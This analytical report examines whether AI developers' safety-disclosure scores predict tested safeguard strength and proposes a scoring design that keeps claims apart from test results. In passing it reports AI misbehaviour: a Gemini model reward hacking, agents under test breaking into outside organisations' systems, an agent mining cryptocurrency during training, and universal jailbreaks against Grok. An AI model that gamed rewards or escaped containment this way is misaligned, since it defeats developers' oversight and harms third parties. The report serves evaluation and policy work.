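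The correlation for HELM Safety is low mostly because of Alibaba, which earned no disclosure points for Model Mitigations but whose model had the highest score on the suite, 0.98. Leaving Alibaba out raises the correlation from 0.12 to 0.72. Google's doubtful entries also affect the results. If Google's HELM Safety average includes the zero recorded for social bias, the correlation falls to exactly 0. If its AIR-Bench average is recalculated from the four category scores, the correlation for AIR-Bench rises from 0.42 to 0.54. These correlations change too much with one company's figures to support a general rule about disclosure.

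The total transparency score tracks the panel's grades better than the points for safeguards alone do, even though most of its indicators don't concern safeguards. Publishing a training run's water use can't make a model refuse dangerous requests, so it is more plausible that a third factor affects both the score and the grades. A company with a large budget can pay people to write documentation and to train safer models, and one that worries about its reputation has reason to do both. Reviewers may also think better of a company that tells them more.

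The models differ as well. Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, and the institute's staff collected their benchmark results in May 2026. The comparison therefore sets Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4 against tests of Claude Opus 4.7, and Alibaba's disclosures about Qwen 3, an open-weight model, against tests of Qwen3.6-max-preview, from a line whose weights Alibaba keeps closed. A company could have greatly improved its safeguards in that year without changing its documents, or the reverse.

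### Other studies of the same question

No published study appears to have directly tested whether disclosure predicts the strength of safeguards. The closest is *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which puts capability, resistance to single and repeated attacks, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability on a common scale. Some open-weight models resisted repeated attacks better than the four closed models, but the governance scores followed a different pattern, so the models' ranking depended on the indicator used.

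That fits the mixed correlations above, but the data are limited. Thirteen of the paper's 70 underlying values are estimates, and the researchers caution that converting results to one scale doesn't make the original tests equivalent. Their overall safety score also combines behaviour with disclosure, so it can't show whether one predicts the other. A more open company would score higher even if its model behaved no better.

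*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) has no disclosure scores, but it offers evidence on whether a third factor is involved. Across 41 models, resistance to jailbreaks ranged from 0.09 for Mistral-Large to 0.98–0.99 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with DeepSeek-V3 at 0.37. The rank correlation with general capability was only 0.34, and models of similar capability differed considerably between organisations. Something about the developer seems to matter beyond how capable its models are, perhaps money, priorities or experience with attackers. A disclosure score might be a rough sign of any of these.

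The study also shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 0.08 with 21 models and 0.34 with 41. Among five of Alibaba's Qwen models, more capable ones resisted jailbreaks better (a correlation of 0.80) but did worse on a measure of misalignment (−0.90), so judging one property by the other would have led to the wrong conclusion.

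Technical tests can measure more than one kind of safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety in normal use and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. A system whose safety is already poor in normal use may get only slightly worse under attack, and a system that does nothing at all is trivially safe. A disclosure score could therefore predict one property but not the other.

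*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) gives an example in which the developer that disclosed less also did worse in safety tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave harmful responses to 11.67% of plain requests and 45.33% of jailbreak attempts. Two small Claude models gave no harmful responses to plain requests, and the Claude series stayed close to zero on jailbreak attempts. DeepSeek had disclosed much less about its safeguards than Anthropic. The researchers suggest that specialising a model in certain capabilities may have made it less safe, but one model's results can't establish that.

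Even a large difference between models may be uncertain. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores. But with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They expect a larger test to confirm meaningful differences, though it could also shrink the gap. They also suggest that Anthropic's good results may reflect how central safety is to its roadmap and public identity. This is possible, but it assumes a link between what a company says about itself and how its models perform on tests, which is the link in question.

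Google's results in Gray Swan's December 2026 tests varied widely depending on the test. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash engaged in reward hacking, exploiting loopholes to score well without completing the task, in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on prompt injection, so no single disclosure score for Google could have predicted both results.

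### Conclusions that the results don't support

Checking one claim at a time avoids some of the problems of comparing whole companies. Readers could check several claims in the safety reports released with models in 2025 against the developers' own test results. Most of these claims were about a model's capabilities, which developers often test to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but treated o3 as below the threshold for high risk. It supported this judgement with four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. These results seem to support the opposite conclusion at least as well. OpenAI may have had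 good reasons for its judgement, since answering questions isn't the same as helping a novice in a laboratory, but it didn't say what result would have put o3 over the threshold.

The transparency index scored OpenAI on o3, and OpenAI was one of only four companies to earn the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results. OpenAI met that criterion, but a reader could easily take the point to mean that the results showed a low risk.

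Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely" help anyone through the main bottlenecks in making such weapons. It mentioned open-ended red teaming but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its test thresholds meant or which tests had led to that conclusion. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on a set of three hacking exercises than an earlier model, which had already completed two of them.

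In these cases the results leave the conclusion unsupported without proving that the models were dangerous. This is a smaller failing, but counting disclosures can't reveal it.

A reported score can also be too low because the developer didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Meta reported low scores on some tests of hacking skill, but other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. As far as anyone knows, Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests hadn't established this. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. Even a careful reader would have had little chance of telling from either original report that the model could score much higher.

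Controlled trials with people would better show whether a model helps novices. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index ran such a trial for the flagship model that the institute assessed. One reviewer called this gap "a big threat vector".

Outside testers' findings don't fully solve the problem, because they often reach the public through the developer's own document. OpenAI told the institute that it agrees excerpts with evaluators but has the final say over what goes into a system card. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards. Both companies said that payment doesn't depend on what evaluators find. OpenAI added that evaluators may publish without its approval if they test the released model, and Google DeepMind said that it checks evaluators' independence.

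### xAI's refusal rates

In 2025 xAI made an unusually definite claim about a safeguard, reporting that even without filters, its models answered 0% of harmful requests in normal use and 1% under a jailbreak. It also said it had filters against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons, but did not explain what they blocked or how well.

Outside checks produced very different results. xAI's model at the time answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. In November 2025, Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, which uses no jailbreaks. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests should score close to 1.

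Both sets of results could be accurate if xAI tested a narrow set of requests that its model had learned to refuse. In that case, the mistake was presenting those requests as representative of harmful requests in general. xAI may also have intended its safeguards to cover only certain weapons. xAI didn't return the institute's 2026 survey, so the index contains no explanation from the company.

By May 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 on HarmBench in the institute's figures, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.94, so the earlier criticism doesn't fully apply to later models. But when FAR.AI's experts guided attacks on Grok 4.5 in July, 77% of the attacks were universal jailbreaks. The improvement on plain requests evidently didn't carry over to determined attackers. xAI's 1% figure was supposed to cover those attackers too.

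Readers can also check companies' claims about rewards for finding flaws against the programmes' terms. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. These offers show some willingness to let others look for failures, although both companies require confidentiality. In 2025, OpenAI earned a transparency point for having a public bug bounty, while Anthropic, whose programme is private, did not. The point depends on whether the programme is public, not on the size of the reward.

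Scorers can also misread bounty programmes. In its summary, the institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but in its grading sheet it describes Meta's AI programme as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour.

### What incidents revealed after the scores

Incidents offer a check that companies can't prepare for as they can for a questionnaire. Several became public after the transparency team had finalized its 2025 scores. In that edition, OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring after release, Anthropic four, Google three and xAI none. The monitoring indicators include ones on reporting misuse and working with governments.

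In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured nearly 30 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The institute's grading sheet cites reports that 12 OpenAI employees had earlier flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account instead, eight months before the attack. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect.

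OpenAI at first said that the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company made its criteria for alerting the police more flexible and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's monitoring found the danger, but the company misjudged how to respond and failed to keep a banned user out. Readers of a list of monitoring methods would have had little warning of either weakness.

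Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation involving OpenAI, over advice ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says the chatbot gave factual answers widely available from public sources. This case is harder to use as evidence about a safeguard because the two sides disagree about whether the safeguard should have blocked the answers.

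Google had disclosed a moderate amount about its model's safeguards and Meta almost nothing, but the cases involving the two companies do not show whose AI safeguards work better. Google faces lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths and self-harm, some of them in connection with Character.ai, a separate chatbot company. Those allegations are unproven. The New Mexico verdict against Meta concerned the safety of its social media platforms for children.

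Two incidents that became public in July 2026 were failures of containment, the measures that keep an AI agent within the systems and tasks its developer has authorised. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Neither incident involved a malicious customer getting past a model's refusals.

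None of the transparency index's 100 indicators mentions containment. The closest match in the AI Safety Index is the indicator on internal monitoring and control, which covers technical measures "to detect and prevent model misalignment during internal use". It is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain and would account for about 4% of a company's overall score if reviewers weighted the four equally. The Risk Assessment domain covers how well companies test for dangerous abilities, but has no indicator for whether the test environment can contain the model being tested.

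The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers could not consider the July incidents. They did have some warnings, such as OpenAI's late completion of outside testing and the Alibaba Cloud agent that mined cryptocurrency during training. The Alibaba Cloud case was a containment failure at a company with no published safety framework.

OpenAI nevertheless came first in Risk Assessment, in an edition published the same month that the Hugging Face incident became public. It led because of the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers, and the incident doesn't show that those judgements were wrong, because they concerned a different safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in Existential Safety. Those low grades don't clearly count as a successful warning, because they were the highest in the domain and the panel mainly criticised the lack of a credible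 plan for controlling far more capable systems.

METR took on investigations of incidents at both companies. Investigators with inside access can ask what an agent did, in what order, and what its developer's monitoring recorded, which researchers can't establish from published documents. But their findings concern particular failures and don't give a rate that can be compared across companies.

### Exposure and reporting

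Of the eight companies, OpenAI and Anthropic tied for the highest score on disclosure about model safeguards, but they also have two of the longest public records of serious incidents. The number of publicly known incidents depends on how often people use a model in risky situations, how often its safeguards fail and how often those failures become public. A long record therefore doesn't mean that disclosure is useless or that these companies have the worst safeguards.

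Suppose company A has 50 times as many risky uses as company B, A's safeguards fail a fifth as often, and A's failures are twice as likely to become public. The public would hear of 50 × 0.2 × 2 = 20 times as many incidents at A, even though its safeguards fail less often. These figures are invented, but differences of this size are plausible between a chatbot with a global audience and a model used mainly by businesses.

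Developers of more capable models are also more exposed to incidents, because an agent that can't break into a computer network won't do so, however weak its containment. Developers with the most capable models have the most reason to test them for hacking skill, and those tests can lead to the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic had. A developer that runs no such tests avoids these incidents but may not learn until much later that its containment is weak.

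Reporting is just as uneven. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed had roughly thirty targets and succeeded against a few of them. Some critics wanted more technical detail, but a company that hadn't looked for misuse would have avoided this criticism because it would have had nothing to disclose. Outsiders may also leave flaws unreported. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that unclear company policies discourage reports, because researchers fear legal action if a company doesn't promise to protect them.

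Some incidents are informative despite these problems. Grok, for example, produced so many sexualised images that the safeguard had clearly failed. xAI had earned no points for model safeguards or for monitoring after release. Low disclosure and a serious failure coincided here, but one case can't show how often that happens.

### Refusals, weight security and containment

Developers' safety claims are easiest to compare with test results for refusals and filters. Of the four developers that said in 2025 that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI published fairly detailed evidence about their filters. Google DeepMind published almost nothing, and xAI did little more than state that it had filters. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the tests, Google's was much easier to break, and xAI's was easier still.

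The order is the same in both, and this comparison is more convincing than the 0.71 because it concerns one type of safeguard and a direct attempt to defeat it. But it covers only four companies, and the models are from different years. The results also fit less neatly on the Center for AI Safety's hazardous virology questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused far fewer than xAI's Grok 4.3. Detailed evidence about a filter is probably a moderately good sign that the filter is hard to break, but a weak guide to what the model will answer when nobody is attacking it.

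There is hardly any evidence for checking what developers say about the security of their model weights. In 2025 Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. OpenAI said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Outsiders can't test any of these statements, though Anthropic's is the most useful because it includes a specific exception.

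Theft is also rare and may go unnoticed, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that a company's weights are safe. Mistral probably earned the transparency point for describing how it prevents theft, though it lets anyone download the weights of Mistral Large 3, its flagship in the 2026 index. The theft of its code repositories raises doubts about its general security but doesn't show whether it could protect a model it wanted to keep closed.

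The gap between what the scores cover and what has gone wrong is widest for containment. A developer could earn every point in the transparency index without describing how it confines its agents, and an outside tester with a customer account can't reach the internal systems where the agents run. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores were therefore no guide to the failures of July 2026. A company with no reported failure may have good containment, but it may instead have less capable agents or not be checking its logs.

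## Building a score that keeps claims and test results apart

A developer's filter may have passed an outside test while the only evidence for its containment is the developer's own word. A single total hides that difference. A scorer can show it by keeping a separate record for each safeguard and calculating a total last, if at all. Older ratings of nursing homes, restaurants and corporate sustainability offer evidence on several of the choices involved.

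### A procedure

1. List the safeguards by harm. Start from harms such as help with a biological weapon or theft of the model's weights, and write down the safeguards that any developer would need against each. Use the same list for everyone, leaving out only safeguards that can't apply, such as protection for weights that anyone can download. If each developer supplied its own list, it could raise its percentage by mentioning fewer safeguards.
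2. For each safeguard, record the developer's claim, the strongest kind of evidence available (from a bare promise to a real incident), the result, the date and the model version. One entry might read: biological misuse, outside test by Gray Swan, 2.9% of single jailbreak attempts succeeded, December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra. Choose the pass mark before seeing the results, and print the figure beside the verdict. Astra would pass with a limit of 5% and fail with a limit of 1%.
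3. Mark unknowns as unknown. A safeguard that nobody has tested gets neither a pass nor a fail, however well or badly the developer describes it.
4. Publish the claims in one column and the test results in another before calculating any total. Have different people fill in the two columns.
5. If you publish a total, state the weights, recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights and say which positions change.
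6. Give each result an expiry date. An old pass becomes unknown again, but a failure stays until a new test shows that the developer has fixed the problem.

### Two developers and five safeguards

In this invented example, developer A discloses all five safeguards on the list. Testers have checked two of them, and one failed. Developer B discloses three, and all three have passed testing.

| Safeguard and harm | A's claim | A's test result | B's claim | B's test result |
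|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter (biological weapons) | Disclosed | Passed: outside test, June 2026, model A2 | Disclosed | Passed: outside test, June 2026, model B4 |
| Refusal training (hacking) | Disclosed | Failed: outside test, June 2026, model A2 | Disclosed | Passed: outside test, June 2026, model B4 |
| Account monitoring (repeated misuse) | Disclosed | Unknown | Disclosed | Passed: check with inside access, May 2026, model B4 |
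| Weight security (theft) | Disclosed | Unknown | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Containment (agents breaking out) | Disclosed | Unknown | Not disclosed | Unknown |

On disclosure alone, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. The table gives only a range for effectiveness. If *p* of *n* safeguards have passed testing and *u* are untested, the share that works lies between *p*/*n* and (*p* + *u*)/*n*. One of A's five safeguards passed, one failed and three are untested, so A's range is 20% to 80%. B's range is 60% to 100%. The width of each range is the share of safeguards that nobody has tested, which is 60 percentage points for A and 40 for B.

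These ranges run from the worst case to the best case and are not confidence intervals. They hold only if every test gave the correct result. If the test of A's filter was too easy, A's true minimum is zero.

The ranges overlap, so A's safeguards could be better overall, but only if all three of its untested ones work and neither of B's does. That happens in one of the 32 possible combinations, while B is ahead in 26 and the two tie in five. The combinations needn't be equally likely. A reader who trusts disclosure a great deal might give each of A's untested safeguards an 80% chance of working and each of B's a 20% chance. A would then come out ahead 33% of the time and B 26%, with a tie in the other 41%. However, the weak correlations between disclosure scores and test results give little support for that much trust.

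A single number hides all this because the scorer has to decide how to treat the unknowns. Counting them as failures gives A 20% and B 60%, while leaving them out gives A 50% and B 100%. Averaging the disclosure score with the lowest possible effectiveness score gives both developers 60%, so a newspaper could report a tie even though A failed half its tests and B passed all of its tests.

That tie also depends on the weights. If disclosure has weight *w* and minimum effectiveness has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 0.2 + 0.8*w* and B's is always 0.6. A therefore leads if disclosure counts for more than half, and B leads if it counts for less. An index could print this condition under its ranking.

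A buyer with a particular worry can ignore the totals. For hacking, B has passed and A has failed. For theft of the weights, A has described its protections and B hasn't, but neither has any test result.

### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies, which combine many different measures, much as AI safety indices do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, partly because those agencies all try to estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default.

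To find the sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Differences in scope, where one agency covers a subject such as lobbying and another doesn't, accounted for 38% of the disagreement. Differences in measurement accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in weights accounted for the remaining 6%.

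Weights decide who comes first in the example of A and B because the scorer combines just two columns, which rank the developers in opposite orders. Weights matter less when a rating averages dozens of categories. The 6% is also an average over pairs of agencies. In the study's table headed *Arithmetic decomposition*, weights account for 22% of the disagreement between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, and scope accounts for 81% of that between KLD and MSCI. An AI index should therefore publish its own recalculations instead of assuming that its weights hardly matter.

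Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category was more likely to give it high scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after the researchers allowed for the company and the category. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index. Its practices may be better in all five, but some of that consistency could also come from reviewers' general opinion of the company. The halo effect is the reason for having different people fill in the two columns. Whoever judges the test transcripts may not need to know which company made the model.

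One response to the disagreement is to make all agencies use one standard rating. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. The 2022 paper is more favourable to standard disclosures and a shared list of categories. AI scorers could follow the advice of both papers by sharing a list of safeguards and a database of test results, and letting each index choose its own weights.

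AI scorers should find it easier than ESG raters to agree on the tested column, because a jailbreak either works or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what good social performance is. But hidden weights are a worse problem for AI scores than for ESG ratings. With data on 924 companies, the researchers could reproduce the ESG agencies' weighting rules with 79% to 99% accuracy. The Future of Life Institute grades far fewer companies than it has indicators, so countless sets of weights would fit its scores perfectly.

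### Why AI indices disagree about the same company

The table ranks the eight companies that appear in both large AI indices. SaferAI rated five of them in 2025.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) |
| Google | 41 (2nd) | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) |
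| DeepSeek | 32 (4th) | 0.47 (7th) | – |
| Meta | 31 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) |
| Alibaba | 26 (6th) | 0.87 (5th) | – |
| Mistral | 18 (7th) | 0.33 (8th) | – |
| xAI | 14 (8th) | 0.65 (6th) | 16% (5th) |

DeepSeek's rank changes most, mainly because the two indices differ in scope. Only one of its 32 transparency points comes from the ten indicators on safeguards. The other 31 are for disclosures on other subjects, many of which the AI Safety Index doesn't cover. DeepSeek scores low on safeguards in both indices.

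Scope also explains why Google and OpenAI change places. Google leads by six points on transparency overall, but OpenAI leads nine points to seven on the ten safeguard indicators. If transparency were scored on those ten alone, all three indices would favour OpenAI.

The two judgements of Meta can both be right, because Wan and colleagues scored a Llama model in 2025, whereas the Future of Life Institute assessed Muse Spark in 2026.

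The effect of measurement is clearest in the Safety Frameworks domain, where the institute's reviewers grade companies on SaferAI's indicators and partly on SaferAI's evidence. SaferAI and the reviewers rank the five companies they both graded in nearly the same order, with only Google and Meta changing places. But the marks look very different. Anthropic, for example, got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the reviewers. Readers can compare positions across the two scales, but not marks. Even the positions may be out of date, because the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

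The choice of weights matters little for at least one comparison, that of Anthropic and OpenAI on transparency. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed enough to earn every point that OpenAI earned except on two indicators, bug bounties and how long the company keeps users' data. It also earned points that OpenAI did not. Anthropic would therefore stay ahead unless an index gave those two indicators enormous weight.

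### Separate ratings for nursing homes

The US government's nursing-home ratings come close to the design proposed here. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives each home one to five stars for inspections, staffing and quality measures, and displays all three ratings beside an overall one. According to CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and spend several days in the home. The staffing figures come from payroll data that the home submits, and ten of the 15 quality measures come from the home's own assessments of its residents.

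The overall rating depends most on inspection. The Center for Medicare Advocacy says CMS starts with the inspection rating, then raises or lowers it for very good or very bad results on the other two. According to ShiftKey's *The Administrator's Guide to the CMS Five-Star Quality Rating System*, a home with one star for inspection can't get more than two overall, even with five stars for everything else.

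CMS handles missing information differently depending on what is missing. A home with only one standard inspection gets no overall rating, and the public sees "Not Available". If a quality measure covers too few residents, CMS may fill the gap using the state average. From April 2024, a home that doesn't submit its staffing data gets the lowest score for staff turnover.

The best way to score an untested AI safeguard is to mark it "Not Available". Filling gaps with an average is reasonable when there are many similar homes, but among nine AI developers, a company with a weak safeguard would benefit from avoiding tests. Giving a developer the lowest score for not reporting is fair only if a law or a specific promise required it to report.

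CMS also gives less weight to older evidence. In 2023 the latest inspection counted for half of the inspection score, the one before for a third and the oldest for a sixth. In a 2025 memo, CMS dropped the oldest inspection. Gradual discounting suits nursing homes because their buildings and staff may change little from year to year. A developer can replace its model overnight, so a fixed expiry rule seems better for AI. Results from tests of refusals and filters might expire after six months or when the next model version comes out, whichever is sooner. Results from checks on the security of model weights depend less on the model version and could stay valid for a year.

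In the example, A's range would widen from 20–80% to 0–80% when its one pass expired. Its failure would still count, because otherwise A could erase a bad result by waiting. CMS sends inspectors back to confirm that a nursing home has corrected its faults, and adds penalty points if they need more than one return visit.

The pass marks need updating too. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that every six months CMS raises its thresholds for the quality rating by half of the previous improvement in scores. A similar rule would keep an AI safety test useful after every leading model passes it, though scorers would have to explain why a developer with unchanged safeguards had dropped from a pass to a fail.

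### Restaurant grades and the dispute over their effects

An inspector decides a restaurant's hygiene grade, so the restaurant can't get one by describing its own kitchen. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied inspection results, sales-tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. Cities in the county made display compulsory at different times, which helped them separate the effect of the cards from other trends.

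Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue hadn't responded to changes in its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B on average. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, but that could have been because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which had fallen by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they examined over whether to adopt restaurant grades. But their reanalysis, using hospital data for 1983 to 2009, did not support the result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. The original method showed almost the same "effect" in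 nearby counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with those counties and let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends, the estimated effect went from a fall of about a quarter to roughly zero.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles had fallen clearly relative to central and Northern California, though not relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the new grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak seems the simpler explanation, but it undermines only the result on illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

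Better data might not settle the matter. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so even a well-designed study could miss a large effect. AI catastrophes are much rarer than food poisoning, so incident counts are unlikely to show whether an AI safety score prevents them.

Inspection can also produce uninformative grades. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an earlier study by Daniel Ho, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict later cleanliness, and the city shifted inspectors from more serious hazards to settling grade disputes. AI scorers could expect similar disputes from any developer just below a pass mark. CMS publishes a disputed finding at once but leaves it out of the rating until the dispute ends.

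Two other restaurant studies support parts of the procedure. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that, under a voluntary system, some of the best A-grade restaurants chose not to show their grades, while weaker As and stronger Bs showed theirs to stand out. A developer's silence about a safeguard is likewise poor evidence that the safeguard fails. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to earn a second warning. An AI index could similarly print a confirmed failure beside the company's name, so that a good average doesn't hide it.

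The analogy with restaurants is weakest on who can inspect and who is harmed. Health inspectors can enter a kitchen and use the same checklist in some 20,000 others, while AI developers mostly decide who may inspect their systems. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids getting sick, but a weak biological filter would mostly harm people other than the developer's customers, so those customers have less reason to pay for a better one. An AI safety grade may therefore affect revenue less than a restaurant's grade does, except perhaps among business customers who worry about liability.

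### What developers gain from being scored

Once a score matters to developers, they will look for the easiest way to raise it. In the example, B could publish descriptions of its weight security and containment without changing either. If disclosure and minimum effectiveness counted equally, B's total would rise from 60% to 80%.

Publishing a failed test can also lower a developer's score. Suppose A ran the hacking test itself and could choose whether to publish the failure. If scorers average only the safeguards with published test results, A gets 50% if it publishes and 100% if it doesn't. Ranking developers by the bottom of their range removes this incentive to hide the failure, because A gets 20% either way. The top of A's range still falls from 100% to 80% when it publishes, so A would look worse to readers who consider both ends.

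Scorers could go further and give credit for publishing failures. CMS does something similar when it audits nursing homes for wrongly recording residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that can make antipsychotic drugs look justified. A home caught doing this drops to one star for quality measures for six months. If it admits the errors before the audit starts, CMS may instead just hide its quality-measure rating for a while. With similar leniency, developers may confess to trivial failures to collect the credit, so scorers would have to judge which failures are serious. The credit should also go in the claims column, since publishing a failure doesn't fix it.

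Random checks deal with false claims more directly. Federal inspectors accompany or repeat 5% of the nursing-home inspections that states carry out. If a false claim gains a developer *g* points when nobody checks it, the chance of a check is *q*, and a check always exposes the claim, then lying lowers the developer's expected score only if the penalty exceeds *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*. That is 19 times the gain when the chance of a check is 5%, and four times when it is 20%.

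With nine developers and five safeguards each, a 5% sample would cover only about two of the 45 entries. Checking one randomly chosen safeguard per developer would be better, but for weight security or containment this would require an expensive audit with inside access. CMS can give a nursing home one star for staffing if it ignores its auditors, but a private index can only mark the claim unknown and report that the developer refused.

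A cap on untested claims takes far fewer resources. If disclosure could supply at most a fifth of the total, A would score 36% and B 60%, and B could gain no more than eight points by describing its other two safeguards. The cap disadvantages developers whose safeguards nobody has tested. These could include a small company that attracts no testers, or a large one with excellent containment that no outsider can examine. If the cap is very low, developers also have little reason to describe their safeguards, so an auditor who gains access will have fewer claims to check.

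Printing the range is the easiest of these remedies and should come first. Random checks would add the most information, but only if developers agree in advance to let the scorers choose what to check.
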